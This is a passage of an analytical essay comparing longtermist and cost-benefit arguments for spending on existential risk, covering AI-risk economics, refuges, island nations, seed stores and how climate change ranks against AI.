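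Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, raised several objections in an online discussion of the chapter. A government can fund measures one at a time, so a package that barely passes on average probably contains some that fail. Officials also tend to distrust analyses that rest on guesswork. Thornley agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem, but replied that an unbiased one is as likely to be too low as too high. His reply is fair, but officials may reasonably doubt that the estimates are unbiased.

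The argument is also much weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and Ord put its official value of life at about a fifth of the American one, so the benefit to Britain would be about a twenty-fifth as large. Even the most favourable American ratio of benefits to costs, 20 to 1, would fall to 0.8 to 1 if Britain had to pay for everything alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the costs, but Ord pointed out that international agreements are hard to reach even when every party would benefit.

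Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, comes to a similar conclusion about AI from a different model. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. In the model, spending on safety is worthwhile roughly when

ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of income. Jones's main values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk from AI is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3 and it is best to spend nothing.

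Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of runs, but it was zero in the other third. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). The average depends on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so it is better evidence that large spending could make sense than that 8.1% is the right amount.

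### When living people gain from taking risks

Counting only the living doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive would gain from developing superintelligence. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

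(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom allows for delays that make AI safer, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than a decade. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

Other economic models justify far less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a benevolent planner would develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction was below 0.28%, even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year. Much of the gap arises because extra wealth matters less as people get richer, whereas Bostrom counts more than a thousand extra years of life. His result is compatible with spending heavily on safety, since people who could live for centuries have more to lose. But it means that someone who cares only about living people might accept a risk of extinction that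 would horrify most longtermists.

### Overshoot

Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on the standard longtermist argument because it "overshoots". If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice now. For instance, Ord imagined a policy that halved incomes to lower the risk by one in a million. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the policy would save 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $700 trillion, several times the world's yearly income.

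Such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and fund them by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call this "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt such a policy and keep it.

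They also think that this policy would reduce existential risk only a little more than cost-benefit analysis would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each later measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the first chance would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If an observatory had already halved the second chance, the same research would reduce the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

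This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in. If Ord is right that cost-benefit analysis would support only a smaller package, the two policies differ more than Shulman and Thornley suggest.

Shulman and Thornley would narrow the gap with "altruistic willingness to pay", meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for counting this when it assessed rules on access to buildings. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued access for those who do at only pennies each. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which do little for most people now alive. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but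 Shulman and Thornley don't want them to lobby for more spending than citizens' willingness to pay supports.

### Ord's reply

Ord was sympathetic to the argument that concern for living people is enough to justify substantial spending, but he didn't think it quite succeeded. He also denied that longtermism has to demand too much of people alive today. Most people think that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but don't conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, someone can care equally about people in every century and still limit what the present generation has to give up.

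People can also care about humanity's survival without adding up future lives. Ord thinks they can feel that they belong to a partnership of some 10,000 generations and have a duty not to be the generation that ends it. His long-term target of spending perhaps 1% of the world's income on protecting humanity's future is not extreme.

He also thought cost-benefit analysis was a poor way to win people over. It may persuade officials who have to apply such tests, but it bores or even repels many voters and politicians. Elected leaders can appeal to moral ideals as well as interests, as they did when they ended slavery.

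Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said that a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. He had no objection to moral appeals for measures that pass the test. The remaining disagreement is fairly small and is mainly about whether a government may go beyond what its citizens would pay for. Ord seems right that a government may sometimes lead public opinion, but Thornley's question about how much risk reduction is enough still needs an answer, and a duty to past generations doesn't provide one.

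The evidence on persuasion is limited. Coleman and colleagues' short course in expected value reasoning failed, which fits Ord's doubts about calculations, but their experiment didn't test whether an appeal to humanity's survival would work better.

### Baum's survey of actions

Some measures to prevent catastrophe may not require people to care about catastrophes at all. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts that the far future matters but notes that few people act on it. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year, so they valued such a life about 1/87 as much as one saved today.

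Baum looked for other reasons to reduce each of eight kinds of global catastrophic risk, from environmental change to contact with extraterrestrials. Nearly all of these catastrophes could strike soon, so people now alive would benefit from reducing the risk. Many of the measures also have "co-benefits", which are worth having even if no catastrophe comes. Better insulation saves money, a stronger public health system helps in ordinary epidemics, and peace frees resources for other uses. Governments can also build precautions into work they already do, as town planners do with flood defences.

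A few measures might make sense only for the sake of the far future. Baum's examples include permanently blockading islands against disease, giving up promising technologies and drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. But he concluded that people could reduce "probably a large majority" of the total risk without appealing to the far future.

The survey shows that ordinary motives support some action against almost every danger, but Baum left it to later research to measure how much risk each action would remove. The "large majority" is therefore an informed guess. People might, for example, insulate their homes to save money and still emit enough carbon to cause dangerous warming.

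### Whose lives count

If the interests of living people are enough to justify them, a government can adopt most of these policies without ranking extinction first, and Torres could support them too. Its priorities would differ somewhat from those of a government that did rank extinction first. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war this century is 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so preventing nuclear war is a higher priority for a government that counts deaths. But this argument does not rebut the charge against people who do rank extinction first, and cost-benefit analysis can make deaths look minor in other ways.

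The American calculation leaves out foreigners. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill about 183 million Americans, so the calculation omits over 96% of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley see a case for including the rest, and federal guidance from 2023 took a global view in some cases, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*. The Trump administration has since revoked that guidance. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the revocation also replaced a 2% discount rate with the older rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a death fifty years from now counts for about 3% of a death today, even if the victim is a child who is already alive.

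Including foreigners in a cost-benefit analysis wouldn't give their lives equal weight. The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford to pay, so if each country uses its own figure, an American life counts for about five times as much as a British one, and far more than one in a poor country. Beckstead's suggestion about lives in rich countries depended on their effect on the future, but cost-benefit analysis can favour the rich without considering the future.

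Officials and analysts can also change the dollar value they assign to a life or assign none. In 2004 the judge Richard Posner used $50,000 per life to estimate the cost of a particle accelerator accident that destroyed the Earth, because the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a small risk of death does not make a life worth less, and uses a standard value of $5 million instead. For six billion people, this raises the loss from $300 trillion to $30 quadrillion. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health harm from soot and ozone. Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* says this will make pollution controls much harder to defend.

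The method doesn't require any of these choices. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, gives all generations equal weight and uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation.

But counting every living person equally creates a different problem for the package. Reducing a risk to 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. If the package costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with the larger reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. $400 billion is more than could ever be spent on nets, and the cheapest parts of the package might save lives for much less than its average cost. Still, the package passes the American test largely because the test uses a value of $7 million or more for an American life. Someone who wanted to save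 as many living people as possible, wherever they lived, would buy nets first.

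## Measures that prevent extinction but save few lives

A bunker for a few thousand people would compare even worse with malaria nets than the package does, yet someone who ranks extinction first may strongly favour it. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people now alive. Their main example is the refuge, a well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Island refuges, stores of seeds and knowledge, and settlements on other planets have a similar purpose, though some would also save a great many living people.

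### A refuge compared with protective equipment

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of extinction, and a refuge for 10,000 people would halve it. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, and a stock of protective equipment would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The expected number of living people saved is

refuge: 10,000 × 0.05% = 5

equipment: 1 billion × 10% × 5% = 5 million.

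Counted this way, the equipment is a million times better than the refuge. To compare their long-run effects, let u again be the expected share of the future's value that the pandemic would destroy. If u is 1% and the equipment prevents a tenth of that loss too, it saves 5% × 10% × 1% = 0.005% of the future's value. The refuge saves 0.05%, ten times as much, if its occupants are certain to rebuild.

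The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Refuge saves | Equipment saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| The pandemic would destroy 20% of the future's value | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| The refuge removes 1% of the extinction risk instead of half | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| The refuge's occupants have a 5% chance of rebuilding | 0.0025% | 0.005% |
| The equipment also removes a tenth of the extinction risk | 0.05% | 0.015% |

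The equipment comes out ahead in the second, third and fourth rows. The comparison also depends on how many people are still to come. If the number is 10¹⁴, the refuge's 0.05% is worth 50 billion lives. If it is only ten billion, the 0.05% is worth 5 million lives, no more than the equipment saves among people already alive. For someone who sees no value in creating future people, the equipment remains a million times better.

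### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a more general way to see where the two aims diverge. They divide protection into prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction from a given danger is

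p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one we can halve the most times with a given budget. The easiest improvements in each layer run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three layers. Large asteroids are one exception because they do worldwide damage as soon as they hit, which leaves little scope for response. The money there should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

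But someone who counts deaths would not value the layers equally. Suppose c and g are both 10% and e is 1%, and a global catastrophe kills four billion people. The chance of extinction is 0.01%, and the expected death toll is about 40 million. Halving c or g halves both figures. A refuge for 10,000 people that halves e also halves the chance of extinction, but it saves only half a life in expectation.

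Safer laboratories and early detection of new diseases therefore both save lives and help prevent extinction. Some resilience measures can do the same, such as food supplies that keep billions of people alive through a nuclear winter. The two aims diverge only when a resilience measure protects very few people.

### Sealed refuges

The example's least certain assumption is that the refuge would halve the risk. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reasons that a refuge pays off only if a catastrophe happens, the occupants survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He reviewed the proposed catastrophes and found few that fit these conditions.

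Some disasters are too destructive for a refuge to help. A hostile superintelligence, for example, could easily find the survivors. Earthquakes and hurricanes are not destructive enough to make a refuge necessary for human survival. A refuge is also little help if the environment stays damaged for a very long time. Beckstead found just two candidates for a disaster in which the occupants of a refuge might be the only survivors. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. There is no public record that anyone has built one, and the fallout would probably be too uneven to kill everybody. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, which would have to reach submarine crews and more than 100 largely isolated peoples to do so.

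After a nuclear winter or a social collapse, many people outside any refuge would still be alive, and together they would have far more food and equipment than a refuge could hold. A refuge might still help by keeping skilled people and supplies together and hidden from anyone who wanted to take them. Its occupants might also be more likely than isolated peoples to rebuild industry, if Mokyr is right that doing so requires an unusual scientific culture. Beckstead thought these possibilities deserved more study, but guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and food would do more to prevent a permanent collapse.

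This argument is a convincing reason not to assume that a new refuge would halve the risk of extinction, but it gives weaker support to the claim that refuges add almost nothing, because Beckstead considered only one catastrophe at a time. He also noted that existing shelters generally hold at most about a year's food, so they could not sustain people through a longer disaster.

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* gives a more hopeful view of refuges that don't depend on the Earth's surface at all. Their occupants could make food chemically, and underground refuges could get rid of waste heat through pipes, groundwater or ice. These ideas address how to build such a refuge, but Beckstead's doubt was mainly about how often one would matter.

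Mirror life may be an exception to his argument. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that an international group of scientists warned at the end of 2024 about organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural biological molecules, which the group considered an existential risk. If mirror bacteria spread through the environment, remoteness might protect nobody, and a shelter with very clean air could protect people in a way that existing refuges can't.

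*Last Line of Defense* proposes a minimal shelter, essentially an inflatable plastic room with several air filters in a row. Its designers are moderately confident that they can get the filters to let through only about one particle in 10¹⁴. Advocates think a shelter might cost as little as $10,000. At that price, a million would cost $10 billion, so they need not be limited to a select few people. But one reader objected that mirror bacteria might do most of their harm by disrupting the biosphere and the food supply, and filtering the air would not provide food.

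### Islands

An island refuge uses a whole country as the shelter. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, suggested ranking island nations by how well they could keep humanity going, so that the most suitable could prepare. They tested the method on 20 island states.

COVID-19 provided a partial test. According to *No Place to Hide?*, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 in other places, even though the islands generally scored worse on health security. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show how islands would cope with a much deadlier disease, which might also stop the ships that bring their fuel and medicine.

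Boyd and Wilson later studied nuclear winter. In their worst scenario, a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and world food production falls by about 80%. Only five of 38 island nations could still produce 2,200 calories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people, and New Zealand another four million. These figures are preliminary, and Boyd and Wilson revised them slightly without changing their conclusions. Researchers disagree about how much soot a war would produce, and some expect far less.

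An island would need more than food to stay industrial. Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive with most of its technology intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree, because the country depends on imported fuel and on parts it can't make. Without trade, failures in transport, electricity and communications could worsen one another until New Zealand was reduced to something like eighteenth-century farming, leaving a surviving humanity that would still have to rebuild.

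They want New Zealand to repeat a 1987 study of how a nuclear war would affect it, add the loss of trade to its national risk assessment, and rehearse its plans. In a statement from the University of Otago, Wilson also suggested that New Zealand plan jointly with other islands such as Australia.

Boyd points out that this kind of refuge protects everyone who already lives there. If there were a 5% chance of a nuclear winter, and preparation cut each New Zealander's risk of dying in it by 10 percentage points, it would save 25,000 of the country's five million people in expectation, compared with five people for the refuge in the earlier example. Island refuges therefore benefit people alive today as well as future generations, and a government could justify much of the preparation to its own citizens. The refuges would do less for everyone else, since 85 million people is about 1% of humanity.

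### Seeds and knowledge

Seed stores can also serve both aims. *No Place to Hide?* notes that in a severe nuclear or volcanic winter, most countries would have no suitable crop varieties within their borders. Cold-tolerant seeds could then feed people within a few seasons and help later generations farm. However, the review counts the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, among the facilities that countries rely on but might not be able to reach after a disaster. Local stores, and farmers who keep growing traditional varieties, would be more useful if transport broke down.

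An archive of knowledge would save hardly anyone during the catastrophe. It is meant to help the survivors' descendants recover lost skills, and the world's libraries already do much of that. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, doubted that modern books and machines would be much use to a tiny population, because a hundred people can't run an industrial society and might have to start by hunting and gathering. He suggested putting real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, along with their tools.

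Beckstead replied that many people with those skills would probably survive outside a refuge. That makes Hanson's refuge less necessary but doesn't affect the point about archives. Instructions for making charcoal or simple tools would be useful long before a manual for a power station, so an archive would have to last until its readers were ready for the harder material.

### Settlements beyond Earth

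A settlement on Mars would protect against dangers that reach everywhere on Earth at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a deadly toxin that spreads through the whole atmosphere. To provide this protection, the settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth, which nobody has come close to achieving.

Elon Musk has proposed moving a million people to Mars over several decades. If all of them would survive a catastrophe that had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, the settlement would save 1,000 of them in expectation, though living on Mars could easily kill more than that. The benefit to people who stayed behind would be close to zero.

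Refuges on Earth would be far cheaper than space settlements. A commenter on *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a call to build them, thought a Mars colony would cost many times more without being much safer. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* suggests offsetting the cost by adding refuges to space missions that have scientific, political or commercial goals. That makes sense if the missions would happen anyway, but it isn't a reason to fund a settlement as insurance.

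### Who gets a place

Existing shelters differ in who gets a place. Switzerland tries to include everyone. According to figures Beckstead cites, its 300,000 communal bunkers could hold the whole population of 7.6 million, with a million places left over. During the Cold War, the United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its government, including a secret one for Congress under a resort hotel. Private companies sell places, and by 2012 one of them, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned spaces.

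None of these methods picks the people best able to rebuild. One American government bunker, Mount Weather, was originally all-male, which would have been a problem for repopulating the Earth. But a refuge that admitted people for their skills or fertility would be hard to justify to the taxpayers it shut out. A lottery among suitable volunteers would be fairer. Winning a place could still be a burden, since the occupants of a permanently staffed refuge would have to give up ordinary life long before any catastrophe.

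The same question applies to islands on a larger scale. Australia could admit refugees, export its surplus food or close its borders, and tens of millions of lives could depend on the choice. People who can emigrate before a catastrophe have an advantage. One reader who was deciding whether to move from Britain to New Zealand called Boyd and Wilson's article timely.

### Whether protecting a few weakens the will to protect everyone

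Leaders with places in a bunker have less to fear from a war and may try less hard to avoid one. This worry is reasonable, but there is hardly any direct evidence for or against it. Governments do sometimes treat prevention and resilience as alternatives. *No Place to Hide?* reports that Britain chose to put less effort into withstanding electromagnetic attacks on its infrastructure and more into preventing them. But in *Last Line of Defense*, a refuge designer writes that most work on mirror life should, for now, go into preventing a catastrophe.

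Beckstead noted in his article on long-term significance that it may be much easier to win broad support for preventing disasters that people think likely. This suggests that it would be hard to get public money for refuges over more popular measures, though a few wealthy donors could fund refuges without public support.

Even a small loss of will would matter a lot to someone who counts deaths. In the three-layer example, suppose the refuge makes governments slightly complacent, so that the chance of a catastrophe starting rises from 10% to 11%. The chance of extinction still falls, from 0.01% to 0.0055%. But the refuge itself saves only about half a life in expectation, while the complacency raises the expected death toll by about four million.

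## Extinction rankings and attention to climate change

Critics of the extinction-first ranking often argue that it has already done damage in the case of climate change. Warming will probably kill millions of people but is very unlikely to kill everyone, so anyone who ranks dangers by the threat of extinction will put it well below AI or engineered pandemics. Participants in the dispute tend to mix up three questions: whether warming could cause an existential catastrophe, whether longtermists care about it if it can't, and whether extra money does more good elsewhere because the world already spends so much on the climate. Many longtermists would answer "probably not" to the first and "yes" to the other two, but those answers still leave climate change with a lower priority than its death toll might suggest.

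### The long-run estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe, a category that includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, within the next century. He gave the same figure for nuclear war and one a hundred times higher for AI.

In a 2022 report, John Halstead, who researched climate change for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, struggled to get the chance that warming directly causes extinction above 1 in 100,000, even counting all future time. Warming could also lead to an existential catastrophe indirectly, mainly by making war between great powers more likely. His best guess of this indirect risk was also around 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to get above 1 in 1,000.

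*Climate change*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the direct risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000,000 and warming's contribution to other existential risks at roughly 1 in 10,000. An earlier version put that contribution at 1 in 1,000, according to a reader who quoted it in a discussion of the *Climate change problem profile*.

These are all personal judgements, and they differ by much more than their definitions can explain. But even the highest is far below Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, so whether AI ranks above climate change depends much more on whether his AI figure is roughly right than on which of these estimates is used.

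The case for such low numbers starts with how much carbon people could burn. 80,000 Hours estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would warm the world by about 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C by 2100. In the worst case, the clouds that shade the oceans would also break up, and warming would reach about 13°C. People in the tropics would then be unable to work outdoors for most of the year, and one expert guessed that hundreds of millions would die. But humanity would survive, because much of the land would stay habitable and people could still grow food on some of it.

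Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects to that last step. He argues that Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and that MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. Both questions are easier than whether warming would cause extinction or collapse, because a society can collapse while much of its land is still fertile. The Mayan city-state of Caracol survived one drought with few signs of trouble but collapsed during a similar one, after war and inequality had weakened it. This is a good objection to treating habitable land as proof of safety, but it doesn't provide a higher estimate of the risk, and Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could end in extinction.

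Ord has since become more hopeful. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he points out that emissions are now heading for somewhere between the lower two of the four pathways that climate scientists originally used. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely, although Ord gives no new probability. One commenter on the piece adds that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than before, about a degree lower for some kinds of harm, which could cancel part of the improvement.

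### The deaths that the ranking leaves out

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) reports that the policies in place in 2024 put the world on course for about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. It also cites several projections of deaths from climate change. The World Health Organization expects 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. A model by R. Daniel Bressler projects 9 million extra deaths by 2100 at 2.4°C of warming and 83 million at 4.1°C. Bressler counted only deaths from heat, so deaths from floods, failed harvests and unrest would be additional. The Climate Vulnerable Forum projects 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100 if emissions continue unrestrained.

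The economic estimates are even less certain. Models that add up separate kinds of damage find that 2–3.5°C of warming would make the world economy 1–10% smaller than it would otherwise be. Models based on how past weather affected growth suggest losses of around 20%, but a reanalysis of one of them found a range from an 84% loss to a 359% gain.

Almost none of this affects a ranking based on the far future. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, 83 million deaths count as much as a 1 in 1.2 million chance of extinction. That is about as small as the direct risk that 80,000 Hours considers nearly negligible.

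Comparing warming with AI on both measures shows how much difference this makes. Ord's 10% for AI would mean 800 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone now alive. In 2022, superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction and a 1.75% chance that it would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. Together, these estimates imply at least 44 million expected deaths.

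| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on Ord's estimate | 10% | 800 million |
| AI, on the superforecasters' estimates | 0.38% (extinction only) | At least 44 million |
| Warming, on 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk and Bressler's of the deaths | 0.01% | 9 to 83 million |

On the superforecasters' figures, AI and climate change are roughly level when we count deaths, but AI is 38 times as important when we count existential risk. On Ord's figure, AI ranks first by either measure. Halstead claimed that his priorities would hold even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The table shows that this is plausible for someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as Ord does. For anyone closer to the superforecasters, climate change ranks lower because the ranking puts extinction first.

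### Torres's article and the replies

The best-known attack on this ordering is *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), which published it, described its target as the "dangerous claim" that climate change is not an existential threat to humans.

Torres focused on *What We Owe the Future*, where MacAskill found it hard to see how even 7–10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. MacAskill's best guess was that farming would survive 15°C of warming, because temperatures would stay below lethal limits for crops in most regions. Torres sent the section on farming to Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, who called the 15°C claim "complete nonsense". Kemp told Torres that it was "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because farming was still possible in some places.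 Both quotations appear in *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post that attacks MacAskill in much stronger terms.

One reader of Torres's article explained the error in MacAskill's claim about crops. MacAskill had relied on the temperatures that kill a plant, around 45–47°C, but according to his own source, crops can also lose nearly all their yield if it is 30–34°C when they flower. This seems to merit a correction, since the argument that farming would continue depends on crops producing food, not just surviving.

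Torres's broader accusation, that nobody could read the longtermist literature on climate without coming away with a "rosy picture", is weaker. Another reader checked the sources Torres cited and found predictions of hunger, refugee crises, wars and millions of people in poverty. MacAskill's passage isn't rosy in context either. *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes him writing just beforehand that such warming would do enormous harm in the tropics and be "a colossal injustice" to countries that did the least to cause it.

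Torres also disputed the book's fact-checking, claiming that it thanked experts whom nobody had consulted. The book's team replied that it had asked 106 experts for feedback and had mistakenly thanked one who had been too busy to give any. Another of the experts, who had checked the emissions scenarios, defended MacAskill's account of them and compared it to saying that COVID-19 never came close to destroying civilisation, which doesn't suggest that the pandemic didn't matter.

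The same confusion came up in the earlier exchange between Torres and Balwit. In *Current Affairs*, Torres had listed the harms to expect even without runaway warming, including famines, megadroughts and mass migration. Balwit answered in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that longtermists accept all this, and that Torres never argued that warming would cause extinction or a permanent loss of potential. She also noted that longtermists had helped send millions of dollars to climate charities.

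That shows they care about the problem, but they could still be neglecting it. In 2019, *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* argued from inside effective altruism that the movement had "unjustly neglected" the subject. Its author thought warming probably wasn't an existential risk in itself but could make other existential risks worse.

### Whether scientists neglect extreme warming

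Low estimates of the risk deserve less trust if researchers have hardly studied the worst cases. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that they have hardly studied them. The paper called warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme" and cited an analysis which found that IPCC reports discuss such temperatures much less than their likelihood warrants. In the later chapter, Kemp adds that over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C by the end of the century, while under 10% of the reports' mentions of temperature rise referred to that level.

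The paper gives some idea of what lies in the gap. At 2°C of warming, the four biggest maize-producing regions have a 7% chance each year of losing more than a tenth of their production, and at 4°C the chance rises to 86%. On a medium-high path for emissions and population, about two billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study how warming could cause mass deaths, how crises could set one another off, and how climate interacts with other global dangers. They also rejected the usual definition of existential risk as too vague for science and proposed thresholds based on losing 10% and 25% of the world's population.

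Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic climate scenarios but thought that research and public debate already give them too much emphasis. Their example was RCP8.5, the highest of the original four emissions pathways. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), they denied that studying extreme risks conflicts with democratic climate action.

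Both sides could be right about the literature. A study can use RCP8.5 but report only what happens by 2050, before the world has warmed by 3°C, so many studies could use an extreme pathway without examining a very hot world. But Kemp and colleagues may overstate the chance of such a world. They give an 18% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5°C of warming, which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's judgement that the warming is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C and very likely to be below 5°C.

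Uncertainty about how bad climate change could be isn't by itself a reason to rank it higher. 80,000 Hours points out that AI and pandemics could also be worse than people think, and that scientists have put far more work into modelling the climate than into modelling an AI catastrophe.

### Warming as a risk factor

Kemp objects mainly to ranking hazards one at a time. He illustrates this with a story set in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter disables the spraying system. The survivors then face decades of very rapid warming, along with an engineered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand, a country that other researchers rank among the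 best refuges.

No single entry in a list of risks captures this story. Warming, the war and the virus each contribute, and a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same climate. The story is deliberately speculative, but the general idea that threats can combine in this way is widely accepted, including by 80,000 Hours, and the disagreement is over how large the effect is.

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the indirect risk looks very different depending on which dangers warming affects. An extra 1 in 10,000 would make Ord's one-in-six total only 0.06% larger. That seems small for something that could strain relations between nuclear powers for decades, because most of Ord's total comes from AI, which a hotter climate may barely affect. The same addition would make his 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war alone 10% larger.

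Even if the indirect risk is larger, 80,000 Hours and Halstead would rather work on preventing war directly than on limiting warming. They argue that someone worried about a conflict between India and Pakistan can probably do more by improving relations between the two countries than by cutting emissions. This is sensible if war is the only worry, but less convincing if warming aggravates several dangers at once, because cutting emissions would then reduce all of them a little and also save lives.

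### Where the next dollar does the most good

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its list of the most pressing problems and placed it near the top of the next group, alongside global health. Its reasons included low extinction risk, the progress already made, and the amount others spend. The same update promoted factory farming to the top list, roughly level with nuclear weapons. Its case for prioritizing factory farming is based on animal suffering and how neglected the problem is, not on extinction, so the extinction-first ranking can't fully explain the update.

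The available spending figures come from different years, and the two marked with an asterisk date from around 2020 to 2022.

| Problem | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Climate change, all sources | $1.265 trillion |
| Climate change, philanthropy only* | $5–10 billion |
| Factory farming | $410 million |
| Risks from AI* | $10–50 million |

The AI figure has certainly risen since. The only indications of how much longtermist funders have granted for climate work are Balwit's "millions" and Halstead's similar description of a climate fund he helped set up at Founders Pledge, which advises donors.

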